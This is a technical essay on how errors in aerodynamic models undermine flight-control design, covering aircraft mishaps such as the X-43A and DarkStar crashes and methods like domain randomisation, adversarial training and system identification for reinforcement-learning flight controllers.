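$$C_{n_\beta,\text{dyn}} = -0.130 - 3\,C_{l_\beta}$$

A roll derivative of −0.05 gives +0.020, so a small sideslip should die away. If the true derivative is −0.04, the result is −0.010 and the sideslip grows. This error of 0.01 in the derivative reverses the prediction because +0.020 is the difference between two terms about seven times as large. The same thing happens near any departure boundary, where the two terms nearly cancel.

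The sign changes at $C_{l_\beta} = -0.0433$. If the estimate of −0.05 has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the probability that the aircraft is really unstable is

$$P\!\left(Z > \frac{0.0500 - 0.0433}{0.01}\right) = P(Z > 0.67) \approx 0.25$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The "stable" verdict is therefore wrong about a quarter of the time. Halving the standard deviation reduces that to 9 percent. To bring it down to one in a thousand, engineers would have to know the derivative to within about 4 percent (one standard deviation), which is a lot to ask of a measurement in separated flow.

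A controller can sometimes save the aircraft even when the model has the wrong sign. If the illustrative aircraft had the size and yaw inertia of a Hornet and flew at 350 feet per second at 25,000 feet, a value of −0.010 would make the sideslip double about every three seconds. A controller with working rudders has time to stop that growth. If the true roll derivative were −0.02, the sideslip would double about every second, and any delay or weakness in the controls would matter much more.

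### The first X-43A flight

NASA built the X-43A, a small unmanned aircraft, to test an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic airflow. A booster adapted from the Pegasus rocket was supposed to accelerate it to Mach 7. On 2 June 2001, a B-52 released the two together over the Pacific, and the booster went out of control within 14 seconds.

Engineers had analysed the X-43A's booster with a linear model and a nonlinear simulation. The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) gives the predicted gain margin in roll as 8 decibels, a factor of 2.5. The requirement was 6 decibels.

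In flight, a rolling oscillation of 2.5 cycles per second began 11.5 seconds after release and grew. After about four cycles, the rudder stopped responding because the air loads on it were more than its actuator could overcome. Sideslip passed 8 degrees, and half a second after the rudder failed, the right fin broke off. The range safety officer destroyed the vehicle at 48.6 seconds.

The board concluded that inaccurate models had led to a control system with too much gain. Engineers had made an error when adding wind-tunnel data to the aerodynamic model and had misread other results because they had too few measurements. The model also left out how the heat shielding changed the outer shape. The fins and their actuators flexed more under load than the model assumed. The engineers also had not varied the uncertain parameters enough in their simulations.

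After the board corrected these errors, the predicted gain margin fell to less than 2 decibels, so a gain increase of about a quarter would be enough to make the booster unstable. The simulated booster was still stable, and it lost control only when the board combined all the corrections with variations in the uncertain parameters. But the corrected model would have been enough to stop the flight, because the required margin was 6 decibels. Checking safety margins can therefore reveal a danger that the nominal simulation does not show, provided that the model is roughly right.

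Mach number, angle of attack and dynamic pressure all stayed close to plan until the rudder stalled, so the error did not come from extreme angles. But the booster was flying near the speed of sound at a much lower altitude than a normal Pegasus, and the dynamic pressure at Mach 1 was more than double the usual figure. Engineers had reused models from the successful Pegasus for conditions in which it had never flown.

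*Review of X-43A Return to Flight Activities and Current Status* (Reubush, Nguyen and Rausch) describes what changed before the next attempt. The team improved the models of the aerodynamics, structure, actuators and autopilot, and added a second motor to each fin actuator. They also removed about 3,350 pounds of propellant so that the booster could start from the usual 40,000 feet, where the air loads are lower. NASA and the booster's manufacturer ran separate simulations with deliberately wide uncertainty ranges and compared the results. The second flight succeeded in March 2004, but so many things had changed that its success does not show how much the better models contributed.

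### The DarkStar take-off crash

The RQ-3 DarkStar was an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft designed to take off, fly and land by itself. It flew successfully for 20 minutes on 29 March 1996. On its second flight, on 22 April, it pitched up just after take-off, stalled and crashed.

According to Aviation Week's *DarkStar crash linked to inaccurate prediction of ground effect*, a programme official said faulty modelling of ground effect made DarkStar oscillate in pitch during its take-off run. FlightGlobal reports that the team had changed the flight control software and take-off technique since the first flight. The Pentagon called the crash "directly traceable to deficiencies in the modelling and simulation" of the aircraft.

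These explanations are compatible. The model probably had the same error on the first flight, but the original software and technique did not expose it. That flight tested only one combination of aircraft, software and technique, and the team then replaced the software and the technique. Similarly, if engineers retrain a learned controller after a successful flight, that flight tested the controller only as it was before retraining.

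The contractors revised their simulation after the crash. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an independent review concluded that they understood the cause and that the simulation now matched the data. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Lockheed-Martin RQ-3 DarkStar* adds that engineers modified the second aircraft to make it more stable. That aircraft flew in 1998, but the Department of Defense ended the programme in January 1999 because of cost and continuing problems with aerodynamic stability.

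### Wing drop on the F/A-18E/F

The F/A-18E/F Super Hornet had two separate wing-drop problems during its development, and neither showed up in the predictions made before it flew.

The journalist Graham Warwick reported sudden rolls of up to 30 degrees in hard manoeuvres just below the speed of sound, which made it difficult for a pilot to keep a gun on target. Airflow over the fairings that cover the wing's folding hinges appeared to make one wing stall before the other. According to the Office of Naval Research's *abrupt wing stall*, the flight control computer could not compensate in time because the motion was too quick and the range of conditions too narrow.

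Finding a fix took 315 test flights. Warwick's report on the effort quotes a US Navy captain who helped lead the programme: "The windtunnel was not a good predictor of the problem". *Accomplishments of the Abrupt-Wing-Stall Program* (Hall, Woodson and Chambers, 2005) describes the fix, which combined a new schedule for the leading-edge flaps with a porous door on the fairing.

The captain's statement needs some qualification. In *A Recurring Nightmare*, Niewoehner (2011), who flew most of the tests, says the wind-tunnel data had contained clues that nobody was prepared to interpret, though he thinks engineers of the 1950s would have recognised them. If he is right, the failure lay partly in how people interpreted the data, and a simulation built from the same data would have reflected their interpretation.

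The other problem appeared in 1996 at low speed with the flaps set for landing, when a sudden roll is dangerous because the ground is near. In *Free-to-Roll Investigation of Uncommanded Lateral Motions for an Aircraft with Vented Strakes*, Bryan, Owens and Barlow (2005) investigated whether a wind tunnel could have predicted the problem. They first held a one-tenth scale model still and measured the forces on it for ten seconds at each angle, then put it on a mount that let it roll freely.

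The averaged forces showed no sign of the problem between 12 and 15 degrees angle of attack, but the freely rolling model swung strongly in this range, where the real aircraft had dropped a wing. Averaging had hidden fluctuations in the rolling moment. Aerodynamic tables normally hold such averages, so in a simulation based on them, the simulated aircraft would have flown smoothly through the dangerous range.

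Anyone relying on the averages would have missed a danger at 13 degrees and raised a false alarm at 16. Vents at the wing root caused the problem, and closing them cured it in flight. At 16 degrees with the vents open, the averaged data showed a sudden rolling moment that looked like a warning of wing drop, but the free model rolled to a new angle and stayed near it. With the vents closed, the averaged data looked harmless, but the model moved more than it had with them open.

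The free-to-roll test therefore did better than the static one, though Bryan and colleagues already knew which angles to examine. They also conclude that neither kind of test is enough alone, because the free-to-roll test shows that a motion occurs and the force measurements help explain why.

### The falling leaf

Older F/A-18 Hornets had a different problem, called the falling leaf, in which the aircraft swung from side to side as it fell. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, describe roll rates of up to about 120 degrees per second and angles of attack of up to 70 degrees. The US Navy lost several aircraft this way. In 2001, engineers revised the control law so that the ailerons also responded to sideslip and its rate of change, which suppressed the falling leaf in flight tests.

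Since the outcome is known, the two laws are a good test of analysis methods. A useful method should show that the revised law is clearly safer. The table gives results from both parts of the study by Chakraborty and colleagues.

| Measure | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Aileron gain margin | 43.4 dB | 37.1 dB |
| Rudder phase margin | 69.5° | 70.8° |
| Tolerated error that mixes the control channels | 33% | 49% |
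| Tolerated error in the main stability derivatives | about ±36% | about ±50% |
| Sideslip from which the aircraft recovers | ±14° | ±21° |
| Angles of attack from which it recovers | −15° to 55° | −32° to 72° |

The first four rows come from linear analysis, which describes small motions around steady flight. The classical margins in the first two rows do not distinguish the laws. Both laws far exceed the usual requirements of 6 decibels and 45 degrees, and the original has the larger aileron margin. The next two rows use a more advanced linear method, based on the smallest combination of simultaneous errors that would destabilise the aircraft. The revised law does better on this measure, but the original also appears robust.

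The simple departure criterion also fails to predict the falling leaf. With the aerodynamic coefficients that Chakraborty and colleagues published, $C_{n_\beta,\text{dyn}}$ is positive at every angle of attack from 0 to 60 degrees, although weathervane stability disappears at about 30. The criterion tests whether sideslip diverges steadily, but in the falling leaf sideslip oscillates with a large amplitude.

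For the last two rows, Chakraborty and colleagues estimated each control law's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the aircraft returns to steady flight. To bound the region from outside, they simulated two million flights per control law and searched for starting states that led to a loss of control. To bound it from inside, they proved that the aircraft recovers from every state in a smaller region. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which behaves like a measure of energy. If the function always decreases inside a region, the aircraft must settle back to steady flight. In a space of seven variables, the proven region for the revised law had about 14 times the volume of the region for the original.

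These figures are less certain than a proof would normally make them, because the proof applies to a polynomial approximation fitted to angles of attack between about −5 and 45 degrees, around a single banked turn. The underlying flight data stop at 60 degrees, so the upper limit of 72 degrees lies beyond any of the data. They also include no measurements in sideslip, so the model assumes that side forces and moments are proportional to it. The analysis also ignores the limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. The ranking of the two laws is more believable than the angles, especially as flight tests agree with it.

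Chakraborty and colleagues argue that engineers originally missed the falling leaf because they lacked suitable analysis tools, not because their aerodynamic model was poor. Their evidence is that a nonlinear simulation reproduces the motion. But that simulation uses flight data published in the 1990s, and Hornets had been departing from controlled flight since the early 1980s, so it cannot show what the original designers' model would have done. Still, with good data, ordinary simulation is enough to reveal the falling leaf if it starts far from normal flight. One run that began at 40 degrees angle of attack and 20 degrees of sideslip went straight into the motion.

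### How far the remedies help

None of these aircraft had a learned controller. The cases are still relevant because the errors were in the simulated aircraft, which engineers would also use to test a learned controller. A policy trained in such a simulation might even rely on those errors.

The most direct remedy is to treat each coefficient as a range and test the controller across it. This works well when the model has the right terms with slightly wrong values. On the illustrative aircraft, the test would show that a plausible error in one derivative reverses the result, so engineers would know which derivative to measure again. For the X-43A booster, it would have worked only with very wide ranges, because they would have been centred on the original model's wrong values. The margin in that model was 8 decibels, so the gain alone would have had to be wrong by a factor of 2.5 to make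 the simulated booster unstable.

Varying a model's coefficients within ranges helps much less when the model is missing a term. The rolling moment that caused wing drop was zero in a symmetrical model, so changing it by any percentage would leave it at zero. Engineers would have to add a moment that appears suddenly, on a randomly chosen side, over some range of angles, and they would need to suspect wing drop already to do that. Testing ranges only near steady flight can also miss a problem. Both Hornet control laws tolerated errors of more than 30 percent in the main derivatives there, but one of them was prone to the falling leaf.

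Unsteady aerodynamic models deal with the missing history. A common approach adds a variable $x$ for the share of the wing over which the air is still attached:

$$\tau\,\dot x = x_0(\alpha) - x$$

Here $x_0(\alpha)$ is the value $x$ would reach if the angle of attack stayed constant, and $\tau$ is the time $x$ takes to adjust. The forces depend on $x$ as well as on the angles. This reproduces the delayed stall of a wing that pitches up quickly. The F-4 work shows that including such effects can determine whether a simulation has wing rock.

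This model requires more testing because engineers must measure the response at several amplitudes and frequencies. It also makes both wings stall together if it uses one value of $x$ for the whole aircraft. Simulating wing drop requires a separate value for each wing, with some random difference between the two. The simulation can then estimate how often a wing drops in given conditions, but not which wing will drop on a particular flight.

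Neural networks can fit complicated aerodynamic data without anyone choosing the form of the equations, but they are unreliable outside the data. Antonakis and Kraïem, in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, note that the networks' predictions rapidly diverge from the truth there, and try to make use of this. They train a network on normal flight and estimate the uncertainty of its predictions by refitting it to resampled data. The refitted versions disagree more where there are fewer data. The controller predicts the flight several steps ahead and adjusts its commands if the uncertainty would exceed a limit, which they set at ten times the level in the training data. This way, the designer does not have to choose a maximum angle of attack by hand. They test the method on a simulated aircraft, including aggressive pilot inputs and flight beyond the stall.

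Disagreement among refitted networks shows where data are scarce, but not where the data are wrong. If someone enters wind-tunnel results incorrectly, as happened with the X-43A booster, every network will learn the same error, so their predictions will agree. Averaged measurements that hide a fluctuating moment would cause the same false confidence.

The remaining option is to keep the aircraft out of conditions where the model is poor. This is often the best choice for a first flight with a learned controller, since a research flight seldom needs to go near the stall. The X-43A team did something similar when they moved the launch to a higher altitude. But this works only if engineers know where the model is poor, and the X-43A team did not know that before their first flight. The aircraft may also need to fly in those conditions. An aircraft has to pass through ground effect to take off,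 and the Super Hornet's wing drop occurred in the middle of the range in which it was supposed to fight.

Gusts also limit this approach, because they can push an aircraft outside the range its controller is designed to stay within. For a fast jet, a buffer of a few degrees of angle of attack may be enough. A small, slow drone needs a much larger one, because the same gust changes its angle of attack far more. That buffer could take up most of the range between level flight and the stall, so the drone's model has to be reasonably accurate beyond the stall as well.

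## How training in simulation carries model errors into the controller

Reinforcement learning tries millions of commands on the simulated aircraft and keeps those that earn the most reward. If the aerodynamic model overstates how well the aircraft flies in some condition, commands that lead there earn too much reward, and training favours them. *Quad2Plane* (Quessy and Richardson, 2022) describes the result as a policy that exploits attributes of the simulator that the real world lacks. An engineer designing a conventional control law relies on the same model but searches it much less intensively for conditions where it predicts good performance.

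### Why the errors do not average out

Suppose a policy can choose among 100 ways of pulling out of a dive, and each really costs 300 metres of height. The simulator misjudges each one by a fixed amount, with a standard deviation of 20 metres, as often too high as too low. Its predictions are right on average. But training picks the manoeuvre with the smallest predicted loss, and the smallest of 100 such predictions typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, at 250 metres. With a million manoeuvres to choose from, the smallest prediction would be about 200 metres, so a more thorough search makes the prediction worse. (This assumes that the errors are independent. Similar manoeuvres tend to have similar errors, which weakens the effect.)

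Testing the finished policy on the same simulator gives 250 metres again, because the simulator still contains the error. Thousands of random flights would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. A separately built model has its own errors, but training has not selected for them. It would predict about 300 metres for the chosen manoeuvre, give or take 20, and the difference would show that something was wrong.

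This works only if the second model's errors are independent of the first's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both teams used the same wind-tunnel data, the second model would predict about 260 metres and most of the disagreement would disappear. Rewriting the simulator catches programming mistakes but doesn't correct errors in the data. Ideally, the second team would also make its own measurements, or at least reanalyse the existing ones.

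The simulator used to train a policy for drone interception flights had an error that the policy could have exploited. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko trained the policy to steer a small drone into the path of other drones. Lift in their model rises linearly with angle of attack and never falls, so the wing produces almost three times as much lift at 40 degrees as at 10. A real wing would stall long before 40 degrees. Instead of modeling the stall, the team added a penalty that starts at 10 degrees. At 40 degrees, the penalty per time step is nearly twice the largest reward the policy can get for closing on its target. The penalty keeps the policy away from the false lift, but the designers could add it only because they knew about the error.

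### Randomising the simulated aircraft

Domain randomisation makes it harder for a policy to profit from any single wrong number. It works as follows:

1. Engineers list the quantities they are unsure of, such as mass, drag and control effectiveness, and give each a range.
2. At the start of every training flight, the program draws one value for each quantity and keeps it for the whole flight.
3. The policy flies that version of the aircraft and collects its reward.
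4. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over all versions.

In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\bigl[R(\pi,\xi)\bigr]$$

where $\xi$ is one set of parameter values, $p(\xi)$ is the distribution from which the program draws them, and $R$ is the total reward for a flight. If a dive recovery looks good only with one particular value of pitch damping, it will do badly in most of the other versions and lose its advantage.

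Training often varies the simulated aircraft's parameters over modest ranges. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the thrust, torque, drag and inertia of racing quadcopters by 10 percent either way. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a simulator for small quadcopters, recommends 15 percent for thrust and torque and 30 percent for drag. Van Hamersveld and colleagues planned to increase the range for their fixed-wing drone from 1 to 30 percent over ten stages of training, but training ended in the stage that used 25 percent. They took the 30 percent figure from earlier work and write that a range that wide reduces performance and may not be necessary.

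The ranges are also centred on the original model, so they carry over its errors. If the real rudder has only 60 percent of the modelled effect, a range of 30 percent either way goes no lower than 70 percent, and training never includes an aircraft as unresponsive as the real one.

Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, point out that a policy without memory may become conservative when trained over wider ranges, because the same response has to suit every version of the aircraft. In an extreme case, if the ailerons worked backwards in half of the training flights, such a policy could do no better than leave them centred. A policy that also receives recent measurements can compare its commands with the aircraft's response and work out which version it is flying, even though its parameters stay frozen.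 Raguse and colleagues give their simulated controller the current observation and the three before it.

### Rapid commands, noise and delay

A simulator can also reward rapid commands that would cause trouble on a real aircraft. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that jerky movements may be optimal with idealised flight dynamics, but they strain a real quadcopter's rotors and degrade its control authority.

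The usual countermeasure subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the change in each command from one time step to the next. This suppresses jitter but has little effect on slower swings. With the weights that van Hamersveld and colleagues used, moving the rudder from one stop to the other in one 0.02-second step reduces the reward by 0.375 units. Spreading the same movement over half a second reduces it by only 0.015 units in total, and the policy can gain up to 25 units in that time by closing on its target. A separate penalty on rotation rates is larger, at about 0.05 units per step for a yaw rate of 30 degrees per second, but still small compared with the possible gain. These figures may help explain why the penalties did not stop the policy from swinging its rudder.

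Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, built smoothness into the training objective rather than the reward. In simplified form, training maximises

$$J = J_{\text{reward}} - \lambda_1\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_2\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(\hat s_t)\rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the policy's input at step $t$, $\hat s_t$ is the same input with a small random error, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages abrupt changes over time. The $\lambda_2$ term discourages very different responses to nearly identical measurements.

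Noise in the simulator works best when it resembles the errors of real sensors. A filter easily averages out errors that are independent from one step to the next, so training with those alone leaves the policy unprepared for errors that persist. Bøhn and colleagues therefore used noise that drifts. Van Hamersveld and colleagues simulated a camera whose estimate of the target's position is off for about a second at a time and which loses sight of the target for several frames in a row.

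Delay needs the same care. The drone-racing study delays commands by a random amount of up to 40 milliseconds. Old measurements also cause delay. The interception team trained its policy with 40 to 50 measurements per second, but on early flights the software supplied only 10 to 20. At 10 per second, a measurement can be 100 milliseconds old before the next one arrives. The team describes matching the two rates as a key insight.

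### Training against an adversary

Random draws seldom produce the combination of errors that would hurt a policy most. Adversarial training trains a second policy to find that combination by rewarding it whenever the first policy loses reward. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a model aircraft based on a Cessna 150, with a mass of 4.9 kilograms and a wingspan of 2.12 metres. Its controller sets the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle to follow looping paths at about 21 metres per second in wind and turbulence.

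At every step of 0.04 seconds, the adversary sees how far the aircraft is from its intended path and motion, and adds a small amount to each of the six aerodynamic coefficients. The goal is

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\eta}\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_k R_k\Bigr]$$

where $\mu$ is the controller, $\eta$ the adversary and $R_k$ the controller's reward at step $k$. Training alternates between the two, holding one fixed while the other improves.

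Marquis and colleagues took the limits on these additions from flight data. The last column of the table gives each limit as a more familiar quantity, calculated with their model of the aircraft.

| Coefficient | Largest addition | Largest change per step | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fore-and-aft force | ±0.026 | 0.018 | A tenth of the aircraft's weight |
| Side force | ±0.051 | 0.029 | 5° of sideslip |
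| Vertical force | ±0.087 | 0.060 | 1° of angle of attack |
| Roll | ±0.020 | 0.013 | 15° of aileron |
| Pitch | ±0.033 | 0.030 | 10° of elevator |
| Yaw | ±0.008 | 0.004 | 19° of rudder |

The limits on the moments are generous, and the rate limits are fairly loose. The adversary can push any coefficient from one extreme to the other in three or four steps, or at most 0.16 seconds, while a control surface on this aircraft takes 0.07 to 0.08 seconds to move 63 percent of the way to a new position. The adversary's additions can therefore behave much more like turbulence than like a wrong entry in an aerodynamic table, which produces the same error each time the aircraft returns to the same condition.

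For comparison, Marquis and colleagues trained other policies with random additions under the same size and rate limits. They trained four policies for each method and training length, then flew each one 1,000 times in simulation. The adversary in these tests had learned against a separate conventional controller, so none of the policies had trained against it.

| Training | Iterations | Mean path error | Average maximum path error | Control effort |
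|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random additions | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m | 6.67 |
| Random additions | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m | 5.16 |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m | 5.56 |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m | 5.01 |

The adversarially trained policies were the worst after 100 iterations, probably because they had not yet converged, but the best after 500. The difference looks real despite the small number of policies, since even the worst of the four adversarially trained policies had a lower average maximum error than the best policy trained with random additions. In the worst flights, the other three groups strayed up to 25 metres from the path, while the adversarially trained group rarely strayed more than 15.

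A policy trained against an adversary for 1,000 iterations also did better than a conventional robust controller that switched between designs for 25 combinations of turn and climb. Under adversarial additions, its mean path error was 2.77 metres, compared with 5.96 metres for the conventional controller. Under random additions, the errors were 2.29 and 4.98 metres. Marquis and colleagues caution against generalising from these results because other formulations and tuning could change them.

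All of these tests took place in the same kind of simulator that the policies had trained in, and flight tests remained future work. The study measured how well the aircraft followed a path, which does not by itself show that it resists loss of control. Lift in this model increases linearly with angle of attack, as it does in the interception simulator. The adversary can change the vertical force by only as much as a one-degree change in angle of attack would, so it cannot reproduce a stall.

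### From simulation to flight on the Skywalker X8

In 2019, Bøhn and colleagues trained a policy to fly a simulated Skywalker X8 drone. The policy reached its targets in all 100 test flights without turbulence and in 92 of 100 in severe turbulence, while a hand-tuned conventional controller reached them in 98 and 86. The tests used the same aerodynamic model as the training, with wind added, so they did not measure how errors in that model would affect the policy. They wrote that it was essential to test the policy against wrong parameters and wrong model structure before any real flight.

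While preparing for flight tests in 2021, the group compared the model with measurements from the real drone and found significant discrepancies, especially in pitching moment. They then gave each parameter a distribution based on its uncertainty, with wider ranges for the damping terms, which came from computed flows rather than a wind tunnel. They also started most training flights closer to normal flight, because they trusted the model more at small angles of attack. The new limit on the starting angle was 8 degrees, whereas some flights in 2019 had started at 26.

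Bøhn and colleagues' first policies oscillated so strongly in flight, mainly in pitch, that the team had to halve the policies' commands to keep the drone airborne. The policies had not oscillated like this in simulation. The team suspected that the simulator had too much pitch damping, so they cut the damping by a factor of ten and retrained, which helped only somewhat. They then took a policy trained with a delay of 10 milliseconds, their estimate for the real system, and saw similar oscillations when they increased the delay in simulation. A policy trained with 100 milliseconds of delay flew with almost no oscillation.

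The team believed 100 milliseconds was far more than the real delay. If so, the policy gained a delay margin of about 90 milliseconds, equal to 26 degrees of phase at 5 radians per second. That margin can absorb lag from any source, so the fact that the remedy worked does not prove that delay was the original cause.

The simulator also overestimated the propeller's torque. The policy had learned to counteract it, so the drone rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. With a new policy trained without propeller torque, the drone rolled more evenly in a brief flight test. The team never fully fixed a third problem, a steady error in roll and pitch angle that did not appear consistently in simulation, but they could compensate for it by adjusting the commanded angles.

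Apart from that steady error, the final policy tracked commands about as well as a widely used open-source autopilot. It also handled winds averaging 12.5 metres per second. These flights support training controllers in simulation for ordinary manoeuvres, but they did not test stalls or spins.

### The interception flights

Van Hamersveld and colleagues flew their policy on a 2.9-kilogram drone with a 1.7-metre wingspan. They estimated its aerodynamic coefficients from three flights. The fit was good for lift but poor for rolling moment and side force, and they relied on domain randomisation to compensate for the errors.

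At first, the researchers could not tell whether interceptions failed because the policy flew the drone badly or because the camera system gave it a wrong position for the target. To separate these causes, they replaced the target with a virtual one. Software calculated where an object at known coordinates would appear in the camera image and passed that position to the policy in place of a real detection.

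| Target | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 passes through the target, judged from video |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 interceptions, 2 misses, 2 aborted |
| Real, manoeuvring | 6 | 3 interceptions, with pilots taking over to avoid a collision |

The tests with virtual targets showed that the policy could fly the real drone, but they did not explain every failure. The drone turned away from one stationary target, perhaps because of a bad position estimate, but the team had not recorded the estimates on that flight. In both aborted attempts, the drone steered away from a moving target, probably because the estimated position was far outside the range covered in the training flights. In later simulations that started from long range, such estimates sometimes led to loss of control. An error in a sensor or filter can therefore give a policy inputs unlike those it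 was trained on, even while the aircraft is flying normally.

The strong rudder oscillation described earlier appeared first in simulation and again in flight, even with the drone's wings level. The policy was not swinging the nose to judge distance, because the oscillation continued in simulation with a perfect camera. It did not seem to be using sideslip as an air brake either, since airspeeds were similar without the oscillation. The size of the swings depended on the perceived distance to the target. When the team fed the policy a false long range, the rudder swung widely, whatever the true distance. This did not explain what the policy gained from the swings, but the simulation had reproduced the behaviour correctly. Engineers who see an unexplained oscillation in simulation should therefore not dismiss it as an artefact.

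After the flights, the team found a mistake in the training simulator's equations. They combined accelerations from two different sets of axes, which made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had still intercepted real drones, which van Hamersveld and colleagues take as evidence of its robustness. That is fair, but an error that made turning too easy, rather than too hard, could have taught the policy to expect turns that the real drone could not make. The team had trained more than 120 policies during the project, and good results in the faulty simulator did not show that its equations were right.

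### Errors that nobody thought to vary

The main objection to domain randomisation is that it covers only the errors someone thought to include. It can correct for a wrong drag coefficient, but not for a missing effect such as wing drop. Quessy and Richardson add that engineers have to choose carefully what to randomise, and that even careful choices don't guarantee a successful transfer to the real aircraft.

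One remedy is to add random forces and moments with no stated cause, which can stand in for terms the model lacks. The adversary of Marquis and colleagues can add 0.02 to the rolling-moment coefficient in two steps. That is twice the value used earlier to show how quickly a small missing moment could roll a Hornet, so a similar adversary for a fighter could produce something like a wing drop even if the adversary's designers didn't know that wing drop existed.

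Some experimental evidence supports general disturbances of this kind. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* compared several forms of randomisation in hardware-in-the-loop tests of a quadcopter. Once training included random forces and a randomised response to commands, varying the delay parameters as well made no significant difference. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, by contrast, recommends randomising coefficients rather than forces, so that the policy learns how the aircraft responds and does not memorise disturbances. The two approaches suit different errors, and engineers can use both.

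A policy may also tolerate errors that its designers never considered. The interception policy worked despite wrong equations of motion, and extra delay made the Skywalker policy stable whether or not delay was the real fault. But both drones were flying at moderate angles of attack, where the missing effects were small enough for feedback to correct.

Neither reply helps much with a stall or a roll reversal. In either case, the real aircraft differs from the model by far more than a small added moment, and a policy may need to move the controls in the opposite direction. Training could include such cases, but only if someone already suspects them and has enough data to simulate them realistically.

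## Checking the model against measurements

Before engaging a learned controller, engineers can have a pilot or a proven conventional controller fly the aircraft and compare its motion with the simulation. They can use the comparison to correct wrong coefficients, and it sometimes reveals a term missing from the model. But it tests the model only in the conditions flown, which seldom include a departure from controlled flight.

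### Estimating coefficients from flight

System identification means estimating a model from measured inputs and responses. These change too little in steady flight, so a pilot or computer moves a control surface in a planned pattern. In the 3-2-1-1 sequence, the surface moves one way for three units of time, the other way for two, the first way again for one, and the other way again for one. The mix of long and short steps excites both slower and faster motions of the aircraft.

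Løw-Hansen, Hann and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Domain System Identification and Validation of Small Fixed-Wing UAV Dynamics*, used this sequence on a Skywalker X8, the type of drone that Bøhn and colleagues flew. They moved the elevator 10 degrees either way, and each unit lasted 0.3 seconds, for a total of 2.1 seconds.

The gyroscopes measure rotation rates, and differentiating them gives angular accelerations. The equations of motion then give the moment that must have acted on the aircraft. Engineers fit the coefficients by linear regression:

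$$\mathbf y = \mathbf X\boldsymbol\theta + \boldsymbol\varepsilon, \qquad \hat{\boldsymbol\theta} = (\mathbf X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf X)^{-1}\mathbf X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf y$$

Here $\mathbf y$ contains the measured moment coefficients, and each row of $\mathbf X$ contains the angles, rates and control positions at one instant. The vector $\boldsymbol\theta$ contains the unknown derivatives, $\hat{\boldsymbol\theta}$ contains their estimates, and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ contains the errors. The estimates minimise the sum of squared errors.

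A small invented example has four measurements, all expressed as changes from steady flight:

| Angle of attack | Elevator | Measured $C_m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −10° | +0.102 |
| +4° | −10° | +0.077 |
| +4° | +10° | −0.119 |
| −2° | +10° | −0.092 |

The regression gives −0.0051 ± 0.0022 per degree of angle of attack and −0.0100 ± 0.0006 per degree of elevator, where the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The first interval is wider because the angle of attack changed much less than the elevator position did.

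Ten seconds of a real manoeuvre, recorded at 40 measurements per second, give 400 rows of data, but neighbouring errors tend to be similar. If each error persists for about ten measurements, the recording contains only about as much information as 40 independent measurements, and the standard formula gives confidence intervals that are about three times too narrow.

The controller can also spoil the estimate. If it always moves the elevator two degrees for each degree of angle of attack, the elevator and angle-of-attack columns of $\mathbf X$ are proportional. The regression can then find only their combined effect, and many pairs of derivatives fit equally well. Engineers therefore add the test input to the controller's commands.

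Output-error fitting takes another approach. It simulates the whole manoeuvre and adjusts the coefficients to minimise

$$J(\boldsymbol\theta) = \sum_i \bigl(\mathbf z_i - \hat{\mathbf y}_i(\boldsymbol\theta)\bigr)^{\mathsf T}\mathbf R^{-1}\bigl(\mathbf z_i - \hat{\mathbf y}_i(\boldsymbol\theta)\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf z_i$ is the set of measurements at instant $i$, $\hat{\mathbf y}_i$ is the simulated equivalent, and $\mathbf R$ describes the sensor noise, so that noisier sensors count for less. The basic method handles noisy sensors well but assumes that no unknown gusts disturb the aircraft.

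Løw-Hansen and colleagues flew their drone in an estimated wind of 9 metres per second. It had no angle-of-attack sensor, so they derived the angle from estimates of the drone's motion and the wind. At 18 metres per second, an error of 1 metre per second in the vertical wind shifts the angle by about 3 degrees. In their data, lift was negative at zero angle of attack, whereas wind-tunnel tests had found it to be positive. Some points also had negative drag, which is physically impossible. The fitted model still reproduced the main forces and moments well, but it was less accurate for altitude, heading and speed.

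### Predicting a manoeuvre kept out of the fit

A model with enough coefficients can fit the noise in a recording, so a close fit is weak evidence that the model is accurate. A better test is whether the model can predict a manoeuvre that was not used to fit it. NASA (2026) recommends this test in its handbook on models and simulations, and warns that machine-learned models especially can match the data used to tune them but fail on other data.

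In *Practical Application of a Subscale Transport Aircraft for Flight Research*, Cunningham, Foster and colleagues ran such a test on a small jet. They fed the engine speed and control positions recorded during a yaw-and-roll manoeuvre into the simulation, and the simulated motion had the same character as the real motion. The jet was flying at 80 knots, roughly in the middle of its flight envelope.

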